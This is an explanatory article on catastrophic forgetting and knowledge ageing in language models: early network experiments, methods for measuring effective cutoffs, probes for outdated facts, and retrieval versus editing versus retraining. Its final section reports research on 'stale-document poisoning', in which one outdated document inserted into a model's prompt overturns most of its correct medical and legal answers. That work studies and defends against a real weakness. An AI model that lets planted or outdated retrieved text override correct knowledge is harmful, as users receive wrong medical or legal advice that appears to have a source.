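# Catastrophic forgetting and the ageing of knowledge in deployed generative models

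## What forgetting and ageing are

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a model's earlier abilities or facts caused by training on new data. Knowledge ageing, or staleness, is the growing mismatch between what an unchanged model has stored and what is now true. Both affect generative models, which produce text, images or other material resembling their training data. Developers can update an ageing model by training it on newer material, but this risks the loss of older knowledge. Continual learning is the field that tries to solve this problem. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes its subject as how a model can keep acquiring knowledge without losing what it has.

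### The vocabulary of training

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer, and they store what the network has learned. Cognitive scientists first measured catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in a network with 2,600 connections. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) used language models with one to eight billion weights in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*.

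Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training. The model goes through a vast body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody has to label the text, since the right answer is the token that comes next, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) explain.

The training loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write it as

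L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If a text runs "Paris is the capital of France" and the model gave "France" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then does the same for the next batch of text, and so on to the end.

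Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. It expresses the same quantity in a form that is easier to picture. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens each time.

Continual pretraining resumes a finished model's pretraining on newer text. It can be much shorter than the original pretraining. Öncel and colleagues used 6 billion tokens for their standard update, while the original pretraining of OLMo 2, one of their model families, used about 4.2 trillion, some seven hundred times as many. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples to give a model a particular skill or behaviour. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good responses trains it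 to answer instead.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In a sentence about a football club's coach, an old version of a model might give "Rossi" a probability of 0.9 as the next word and "Silva" 0.1, while a new version gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is the sum, over both words, of the old probability times the natural logarithm of old over new, which is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. It would be zero if the two versions agreed exactly. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested one update method that adds this divergence to the loss, which discourages the new version's predictions from moving far from the old version's.

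### One fact, two problems

Suppose a model's pretraining text ends in June 2025, while Rossi coaches a club, and the club appoints Silva as coach in January 2026. A user who asks in March who the coach is will get the answer "Rossi". The model's knowledge has aged because the club changed its coach. The model's weights have not changed since its release, and it would score the same on any test written then.

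The developer now continues pretraining the model on the sports pages of early 2026. The model correctly answers "Silva", but it now gives the wrong birthplace for a nineteenth-century composer, which it used to get right, or it has become worse at long division. This loss is forgetting, and it results from the additional training rather than from any change in the world.

The two errors need different repairs. Silva's name cannot be recovered from the old model, because the information did not exist when its training ended. The composer's birthplace was in the model before the update, so going back to the old version would restore it, but would also bring back Rossi's name.

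Model collapse is a separate problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how generative models degrade over successive generations when each one trains on material that earlier ones produced, with rare patterns fading as common ones take over. Updating a model on human-written news can therefore cause forgetting without collapse. A new model trained from scratch on machine-generated text has no earlier training to lose, but it can still be part of a collapse.

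### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found catastrophic forgetting in 1989 in a network that did addition. It had 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units; given 1 + 3, it had to produce 04. They first trained it on the single-digit additions that involve a 1 until it made no mistakes, and then on those that involve a 2. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after a second. The score was 1% by the tenth run and zero by the fifteenth, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research.

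The network forgot the first set because it learned the two sets one after the other, not because it was too small to hold both. When McCloskey and Cohen drew the addition problems at random from the whole set, a network of the same design learned them all.

This forgetting looked catastrophic in comparison with people's. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers lost the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost the first list abruptly. They wanted to know whether such networks could serve as models of human memory at all, and the result cast doubt on that.

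Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached the same result with a different method, simulating networks that studied items one after another and then had to tell them from items they had not studied. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More learning did not steadily improve their ability to tell old items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. Ratcliff tried several design changes, including starting a network with some memories already in place, but none solved these problems.

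Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the network had lost the sums entirely. They rebuilt the addition network and saw the same drop in accuracy. Averaged over five runs, it got 8.6 of the 16 sums with a 1 right after one round of training on the twos, and 2.8 after five. They then retrained it on the ones, mixed with the threes, which it had never seen. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, rising from 12.5% correct to 86.3% in three rounds and 97.5% in five. Some trace of the old sums must have survived in the weights, although the test scores had not shown it.

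That observation has held up, with limits. French notes that later experiments found forgetting that was less shallow. For today's language models, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work that restored seemingly lost abilities by changing the prompt or by training briefly on a few old examples. A low score after an update shows that the model no longer gives the answer, which is a problem for its users, but the knowledge may still be in the model.

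### The stability–plasticity trade-off

Any memory has to take in new information (plasticity) without destroying what it already holds (stability), and French treats catastrophic forgetting as the extreme case of this stability–plasticity problem. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measures a language model's plasticity by its loss on the fine-tuning data, and its stability by how well it preserves its loss on the original pretraining data.

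Because of the trade-off, updating a model to correct ageing risks causing forgetting. Training on football news lowers the loss on football news. That text doesn't mention the composer's birthplace, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model has retained it, but the update may change weights the model needs to recall it. The developer could keep the changes tiny, but then the model may not learn about Silva.

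Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, measured both forgetting and ageing. They took a T5 model with 737 million weights, which had learned from web text of April 2019 and a Wikipedia copy of May 2020, and trained it further on about 220,000 recent news articles, with no precautions against forgetting. They tested it by having it fill in blanks in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They sorted facts into unchanging ones, such as where Barack Obama was born; outdated ones, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, where the newer text contradicts the older; and new ones, which only the newer text contains. After the further training, the share of correct, current answers on outdated facts rose from 1.62% to 10.17%, but the share of correct answers on unchanging facts fell by nearly half, from 24.17% to 12.89%.

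T5 is a small, old model, and the training went through the same articles four times, which Jang and colleagues found makes forgetting worse. Five years later, Öncel and colleagues got much milder results. They updated six models on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing or almost nothing. They then asked the models questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff, and five of the six also improved on events before it, which is the opposite of what a reader of the 1989 paper would expect. Each model's average score across thirteen tests of general ability changed by no more than one percentage point.

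But averages can hide losses. Öncel and colleagues also compared the answers one by one. In the same update, the larger OLMo 2 model, which gained the most, went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the older true/false questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across 191 such pairs of figures, from different models and training settings, losses rose with gains: the models lost about 0.6 of a previously correct answer for each additional answer gained. No setting produced large gains with almost no loss, but 82% of the settings gained more answers than they lost.

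The figure of 0.6 probably overstates the loss of knowledge. A model that knows nothing about a true/false question is right half the time, and any change to its weights will make some of its wrong guesses right and some of its right guesses wrong. That alone would make gains and losses rise together. Öncel and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to facts sharing overlapping parts of the network, so that storing one disturbs others. Both effects may contribute.

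The good averages are also partly due to the data. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The rest had appeared in earlier crawls, so the new data repeated much old material. Öncel and colleagues regard this as an unplanned form of replay, the mixing of old data into an update, and as the main reason older knowledge was retained. They argue that real updates on web data would also repeat old material. That seems fair for a general web crawl, but not for a company that trains a model only on its own latest documents.

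### When losing a fact is no fault

After the update, the model in the example no longer says that Rossi coaches the club. By a strict count this is forgetting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, define forgetting as

F = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (L(θ_T, Xₜ) − L(θₜ, Xₜ))

Here Xₜ is a test on the material of stage t, θₜ is the model's weights just after that stage, and θ_T is its weights after the last stage. If L is a loss, F is how much worse the model has got, on average, at its earlier tests. If the test for 2025 includes "Who coaches the club? Rossi", a model that has correctly learned about Silva will score worse as a result. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish harmful forgetting from beneficial forgetting, which includes discarding outdated knowledge that interferes with new learning.

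The survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) matches a task to each of the three kinds of fact: keep unchanging facts, remove outdated ones and acquire new ones. "Remove" is slightly too strong, because an outdated fact was true at the time. Jang and colleagues class a sentence with a fixed date, such as one about the club Ronaldo played for in 2010, as unchanging. So a good update should replace Rossi as the answer to "Who coaches the club?" but keep Rossi as the answer to "Who coached the club in June 2025?", because losing the second answer would mean forgetting something true.

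An update can also fail by forgetting too little. *Carpe Diem* (2023), which introduced a test of how language models handle changing facts, found that they had particular trouble revising numbers and dates because the training signal from the new value was too weak to replace the old one. How much old knowledge is worth protecting also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues trained models on web data month by month and found that training on old data again helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a long-established programming library whose older documentation remains useful. It worsened the models' predictions on the official documentation of PyTorch, a library that changes quickly.

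## Measuring how out of date a model is

Anyone maintaining a model can find out how old its knowledge is in four steps. The developer's documents state its cutoff. Perplexity on successive versions of the same pages shows the date that the model's knowledge fits best, which is often earlier than the stated cutoff. Questions about dated facts show what kinds of mistake the model makes, and a plot of loss or accuracy against date shows how fast the model falls behind in a particular field.

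### The stated cutoff

Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff of its four current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the model of that name, gives April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* has dates for older models, which some customers may still be running. Counting from the end of the stated month, the gaps on December 5, 2026 are:

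| Model | Stated cutoff | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 39 |

Part of each gap already existed when the model was released. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model came out on June 9, 2026, more than four months after its cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the next model a June cutoff and a September 1 release date, so it was at least two months behind at release. Anthropic's comparison table lists the same cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2 as for 5.1, so a customer who moves from 5.1 to 5.2 does not get a later cutoff.

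"Cutoff" can also mean two things. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff from the reliable knowledge cutoff, which it defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". The two dates are the same for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but they can differ. If a developer gives no date, the release date is a firm upper limit for a model whose weights anyone can download. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating the end of a model's training data, points out that the release date is a weaker guide for a model available only through the vendor's servers.

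Developers sometimes use the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message, to tell a model about some events that happened after its training data ended. Simon Willison quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt that describes a suspension and a dispute over export controls. A correct answer about those events would show only that the prompt is current. To measure how current the weights are, a tester has to turn off web search and check what the system prompt contains.

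### The effective cutoff

A stated cutoff gives the date when the developer stopped collecting text, but not how much of the text was recent. To capture this, *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. The method needs no access to the training data.

They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited pages on Wikipedia and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month they threw out the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements and averaged the rest, which gives a perplexity pₘ for month m. Finally they rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1:

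rₘ = (pₘ − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

The effective cutoff is the month in which rₘ reaches zero. Since the pages stay the same and only their wording changes, rₘ should be lowest for the version that appeared most often in the training data.

The method gave the expected answer for three older models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. All three were trained on the Pile, a public training set with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. RedPajamas was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model fitted Wikipedia text from 2019 best, almost four years earlier.

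Old copies in new web crawls explain most of this. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, an organisation that periodically downloads a large part of the web. Other websites copy Wikipedia pages and leave them unchanged for years, so each new crawl collects the old versions again. Cheng and colleagues searched the RedPajamas data for text resembling their 5,000 pages and found that over 80% of the matches were versions from before 2023.

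Suppose a training set has ten copies of the page about the football club. The first nine name Rossi as coach, and the latest names Silva. If the model's predictions follow those frequencies, it gives "Rossi" a probability of 0.9 and "Silva" 0.1. The coach's name then adds 0.11 to the loss on the old version of the page and 2.30 to the loss on the new one, so the model fits the old version better even though the developer included the new one in the training set.

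Developers try to remove repeated text before training, but their filters miss a lot of it. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents in one training set that differed only in their spacing. Another training set, RefinedWeb, excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site, but a model trained on it still fitted the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because copies on other sites remained. More thorough filtering can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile deliberately includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained without those repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier because the older copies from the web had more influence.

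The repetition that helped the models of Öncel and colleagues keep their older knowledge thus also slows the correction of outdated facts.

A model has a separate effective cutoff for each source. Newspapers rarely rewrite articles after publishing them, so old versions do not pile up as they do for encyclopedia pages. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models trained on the Pile, using 500 *New York Times* articles from each month. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the last crawl in the Pile ended. A model can therefore be current to its stated date on news but years behind on tax rules that many websites have copied.

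A maintainer can repeat the test with little data and compute. The results held with as few as 100 pages and became unsteady at 50, and small and large models in the same family reached their minimum at the same date. The test requires the probability that the model gives to each token of a supplied text, which vendors of closed models often withhold. A maintainer should also look at the raw perplexities, because the rescaled curve runs from 0 to 1 whether the model's perplexity is slightly or much lower on the 2019 version. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the dates it reports do not describe newer models, although the mechanism does not depend on a model's age.

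### Sorting the wrong answers

Perplexity is measured over whole pages, and most of the words on them have nothing to do with any change in the world. To find out which facts are out of date, a tester has to ask the model about them directly. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a team, who chairs an organisation and who owns a company. The answers came from Wikidata, a public database that records when each person took up and left a post. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026, and the researchers kept only years when one holder was in place throughout.

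They count a fact as changed if the answer at the model's cutoff differs from the answer in April 2026, when they copied the database. This label does not depend on the model's reply. They then compare the reply with the full list of past and present holders, which lets them classify most possible mistakes.

Suppose Costa coached a football club until 2020, Rossi from 2020 until January 2026, and Silva since then. In December 2026, a tester asks two models who the coach is. One model has a cutoff of June 2025, when Rossi was in charge, and the other has a cutoff of June 2026, when Silva had taken over.

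| Reply | Cutoff June 2025 (fact has changed since) | Cutoff June 2026 (fact has not changed since) |
|---|---|---|
| Silva | Correct despite the change | Stable-correct |
| Rossi | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| Costa | Stale recall | Anachronism |
| Someone who never coached the club | Confabulation | Wrong, but not through ageing |

These errors need different fixes. An obsolete-current answer was right when training ended, so the model needs text from after its cutoff. Stale recall and anachronism are answers that were already wrong at the cutoff. Either the correct answer was missing from the training data, or the model did not learn it well enough to displace the outdated one. Newer text may not help if it is again mixed with many copies of older text. Confabulation may mean that the model never learned the fact.

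Elbadry and colleagues tested six models with two to nine billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Adding up their counts for changed facts gives 2,139 confabulations, 454 stale recalls and 396 obsolete-current answers. The confabulations, 72% of the errors, were not matched to any former holder. The researchers acknowledge that some of these may be correct old names that the database lacked or the matching procedure missed. Of the 850 answers that did match a former holder, more than half named someone who had left before the model's cutoff. This is the same pattern that *Dated Data* found, here in single facts.

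The models also did badly on facts that had not changed. Depending on the model, 46% to 76% of all replies were wrong answers that concerned unchanged facts and that the researchers did not class as anachronisms. A raw error rate on such a test would therefore greatly exaggerate ageing. The fair comparison is between changed facts and unchanged ones of similar difficulty.

### Detecting changed facts from inside the model

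A model usually gives no outward sign that an answer is out of date. It may confidently name a former coach as the current one every time it is asked. Elbadry and colleagues looked for a sign in the model's hidden states, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. They trained a probe that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score. A high score means the fact has probably changed since the training cutoff.

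The reported measure of the probe's accuracy is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Suppose two changed facts score 3 and 1, and two unchanged facts score 2 and −1. There are four ways to pair a changed fact with an unchanged one, and the changed fact scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

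The probe reached 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. Eleven methods for detecting uncertainty or error averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Those methods can work for a fact that a model recalls only weakly, but stale recalls are often confident. When Elbadry and colleagues flagged the 20% of answers with the most uncertain first token, they missed 55% of the stale recalls.

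Questions about 2026 concern changed facts more often than questions about 2012, so a probe of this kind could easily score well just by detecting the year. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested it only on years after each model's cutoff. With all years included, the AUROC had been between 0.94 and 0.98. They also kept every question about a given fact on the same side of the split between training and testing, so that the probe could not memorise which facts had changed.

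It is not obvious how this can work at all, since the weights hold no news of what happened after training. The probe must be reading something that goes along with later change. One candidate is how often the post changed hands before. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a formula that uses only the fact's history:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ(t − τ))

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, τ is the cutoff and t is the date in the question. A club that changed coaches three times in six years has ρ = 0.5, so the estimated chance of another change within 18 months after the cutoff is 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 53%. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.709, better than every method that relied on the model's confidence. The probe scored 0.905 on the same questions, so it was using more than the rate of change.

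In another test, the researchers gave two models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each model had its own probe, trained with labels that already reflected that model's cutoff. The cause of the signal is unknown, but it was stronger for facts that often appear with dates in a large public training set (0.945 for the top quarter, 0.782 for the bottom quarter).

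These estimates can help decide which answers to check. In a simulation where only 20% of the questions could be looked up, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the change-rate formula and 45% for the uncertainty of the first token. The simulated lookup always returned the right answer, but a real one will not, because retrieved documents can be outdated too. The probe requires access to the model's internals, and nobody has shown that it works on models much larger than nine billion weights. The formula needs only a dated list of past changes, so a maintainer of any closed model could start with the formula.

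### Loss and accuracy by date

Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models predict text less well the longer after their training period it was written, and that making the models larger does not solve the problem. In 2022 Luu and colleagues measured the same mismatch on eight tasks and found that continued pretraining recovered only part of the lost performance. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) summarises both results and offers an extreme case of the effect, using small models that Kocur trained entirely on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The largest model's prediction loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words that entered use after 1918 than on words of the period, a gap that modern Polish models did not show.

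Bits per byte and bits per character divide a model's total loss on a text by the length of the text instead of by the number of tokens, so they allow comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. A model that needs 800 bits to encode a passage of 1,000 characters scores 0.8 bits per character, and lower is better. Researchers usually measure ageing by collecting text from each month, computing the score for each month and fitting a straight line through the results. A rising line means the model predicts newer text less well.

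The slope depends heavily on what the text is about. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced FreshBench, a test that draws on fresh text from several websites. Loss stayed flat on new Wikipedia pages and rose on BBC news. They had a model classify about 500 samples from the two sources, and it labelled nearly 98% of the Wikipedia samples as being about historical matters and nearly 92% of the BBC samples as being about recent ones. A page on the history of India written last month contains mostly old information. A maintainer who plots loss on new encyclopedia pages may therefore conclude that the model is not ageing.

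The curve can also fall for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Loss on scientific preprints dropped sharply around March 2024, even for models that had never seen those papers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that scientists had begun to write more like ChatGPT, which made their papers easier for language models to predict.

The second part of FreshBench consists of forecasting questions, such as which of several ranges President Biden's approval rating would fall into on June 7, 2024. Here Zhu and colleagues reported their best-known finding, that newer and stronger models start with higher accuracy but decline faster. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 66% of questions settled before its release. In the five two-month periods starting at its release, it scored between 36% and 47%. The much weaker Llama-2-7B went from 27% to between 18% and 33%.

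GPT-4 still beat Llama-2-7B in each of those periods, so that comparison does not show that a stronger model is the worse choice for long use. GPT-4 had further to fall, since Llama-2-7B started not far above chance. The task also changes at the release date. A model may have read the outcome of a question settled before its training ended, so it can answer from memory, but it has to predict the outcome of a later one. Much of the drop from 66% may therefore reflect the difference between remembering and forecasting, and a model that remembers more will show a larger drop.

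Zhu and colleagues used the release date as the cutoff, which makes the measurement even less precise. Under that rule, the first five months of 2026 would count as before Claude Fable 5's cutoff, although its training data ended in January. But one of their results does not depend on the exact date: many models did worse on questions from the 20 months before release than on questions from several years earlier, and the decline was gradual, even at the cutoff. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff always have the least coverage in the training data.

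### How ageing differs by field

A single rate of decline for a whole model is of little use to someone who needs the model for one job. *TiC-LM*, by Li and colleagues, shows how differently knowledge of two programming libraries ages. Law is even harder to describe with a single rate, because a provision can stay the same for decades and then change in a day, making what the model learned about it wrong.

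Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this on German statutes. They had a language model write 697 questions from dated versions of six laws, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. Of these, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after November 1, 2024, later than the cutoffs of the two models they tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a notice of termination. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing and signed by hand. Since January 1, 2025, an email is enough, so a model that applies the old rule will wrongly answer that the objection is void.

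Without looking anything up, ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome on 40% of the 115 questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither gave fully correct legal reasoning on any question. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful. A model can get about half of those right by guessing, so the outcome scores are weak evidence of legal knowledge. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 times, while ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, although it was instructed to do so when it lacked information.

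Not all of this failure is due to ageing. When Prior and colleagues gave the same models the provisions in force at the relevant date, the share of correct outcomes rose to between 83% and 87%, but the share with fully correct reasoning rose only to between 46% and 51%. The drop in fully correct reasoning from roughly one half to zero is therefore the better estimate of the effect of the missing amendments.

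The study also cannot show how fast German law goes out of date, because all 115 questions concern provisions that had changed. It measures how often a model fails when a question depends on an amended provision. To estimate the risk for a particular law firm, a maintainer would multiply that failure rate by the share of the firm's questions that depend on provisions amended since the cutoff. If one question in fifty does, failing all of them would lower overall accuracy by only two percentage points. That drop would be hard to see in an average score, even though the affected clients would notice the errors.

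### When the curve does not fall

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, did not find the drop in scores after models' training cutoffs that earlier work would suggest. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, and tested eight models whose cutoffs fell within that period. On average, the models scored 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers.

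They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, keeping the original wording. This time scores fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for the three models tested. On a similar set of papers from an earlier study, three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. The papers were the same age in both formats, so the difference in results came from the form of the question.

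Earlier work had found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench programming problems published after their cutoffs. When Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword the problems so that the same solutions still worked, the clear drop disappeared. They conclude that the earlier drop came partly from memory of the published wording, which rewording disrupts. To check this, they estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's answers, using 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the generated ones.

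The flat curves reported by Zhang and colleagues, who were looking for leaked test questions in training data, do not contradict the results on changed facts. Models may not age on theorems, because theorems don't go out of date. A model can solve a question that states all its conditions by reasoning, whether or not it has seen the paper, but it can't work out who coaches a football club that way.

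Zhang and colleagues' third experiment is closer to a test of ageing. They wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's daily record of current events, then reworded them without changing the answers. On the original questions, all three models scored lower after their cutoffs, but rewording reduced or eliminated the decline. GPT-4o-mini fell by 7.59 points on the originals and 4.99 on the reworded versions, and GPT-3.5-turbo by 2.65 and 0.62. For GPT-4, a fall of 1.04 became a rise of 2.81. They have no firm explanation for the cases in which scores rose, though they suggest that recent papers may yield easier questions.

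Detecting differences this small also requires large samples. If a model answers about half the questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between two periods is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of questions in each. With 100 questions per period, that is 7 percentage points, so a real decline of 5 points would be indistinguishable from sampling error. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes about 800 questions per period.

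A maintainer can deal with most of these problems by giving the same reworded questions to two models with different cutoffs and including questions about facts that have not changed. Suppose the older model gets 35% of the questions about recent changes right and the newer one 60%, while on unchanged facts they score 62% and 66%. The newer model leads by 25 points on the changed facts, but 4 points probably reflect its greater general ability, which leaves about 21 for ageing. Questions from some months are harder than others, but this affects both models alike and largely cancels out. The estimate is most reliable when the two models come from the same developer and differ in little except their training dates.

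## Choosing between looking facts up, editing them and retraining

If a model still names Rossi as the club's coach, its maintainer can get it to answer "Silva" by giving it a current document with each question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), rewriting that one fact in its weights (knowledge editing), or training it further on newer text. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tried all three on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights whose training data ends in December 2023. They wrote questions about 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, such as who was the world's richest person on a particular day. They also asked about events before 2024 and, to check for general damage, gave the model TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test on common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ROME, MEMIT and WISE are editing methods.

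| Method | Recent facts, one date | Recent facts, several dates | Before 2024 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11 | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| ROME | 3 | 1 | 11 | 45 |
| MEMIT | 8 | 1 | 25 | 43 |
| WISE | 11 | 2 | 47 | 47 |
| Fine-tuning (low-rank) | 71 | 4 | 35 | 40 |
| Retrieval | 80 | 40 | 11 | 45 |

Retrieval did best on recent facts, and fine-tuning did nearly as well on questions about a single date. Editing did not improve the model's performance and sometimes reduced it.

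The weights had not changed when the score dropped from 46% to 11% under retrieval, though the drop looks like forgetting. The prompt told the model to use only the retrieved facts, and the store held nothing from before 2024. Liu and colleagues also built a system called Chronos, which has the model write down what it remembers of the period in question and adds this to the retrieved facts. With Chronos, Llama answered 50% of the older questions correctly. Removing that step from the GPT-4o version cut its score on older questions from 64% to 6%. A maintainer who sees old knowledge vanish after switching on retrieval should therefore check the prompt first.

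### Looking facts up

The developer splits the documents into passages in advance and runs each through an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. When a user asks who coaches the club, the system converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and puts their text into the prompt. The model can then take the name from that text. The maintainer updates the answer by replacing a document. This takes effect at once, is easy to undo and works with closed models, whose weights customers cannot change.

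Retrieval adds work to every question, because the system has to search and the model has to process a longer prompt. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval at most doubled the time per answer. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024, turned the differences into 506,035 questions, and used these to update five models with seven to eight billion weights each.

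Retrieval was nearly perfect on the original questions, but that means little because the store contained those questions and their answers. Accuracy was 79% on reworded questions and 66% on questions rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate. On reworded questions about older facts, accuracy declined as the store grew and searches returned more irrelevant entries. A growing store can therefore cause something like forgetting even though the model's weights stay the same.

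Questions that combine two facts are harder. One entry might record that podcasts are named after the iPod, and another that Apple makes the iPod. The question "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" does not mention the iPod, so a search for its wording may miss the second entry. The search found both entries for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, follow-up searches raised Llama's score on questions spanning several subjects from 17% to 32%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 24% to 47%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

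Retrieval can supply any fact that fits into a prompt, but the model still has to apply it correctly. In the test on German statutes, models given the provisions in force reasoned fully correctly only about half the time.

### When the document is out of date

An outdated document is harder to notice than an empty search result, because the wrong answer comes with a source. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often such a document misleads a model that would otherwise have been right. They collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a doctrine under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each model first answered without a document. The researchers then took the questions it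 had got right, added one document supporting the old answer, and counted how many answers became wrong.

When the prompt simply presented the document with its year, an outdated medical document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Ahmed and colleagues ran the version with this instruction on four open models in all four fields, with these percentages of correct answers overturned:

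| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |

The larger models were not consistently safer, and GPT-5.5, a much newer model, was not either. One outdated document led it to give wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly unaided. Current documents were just as persuasive, correcting 97% to 100% of wrong medical answers without making any correct ones wrong.

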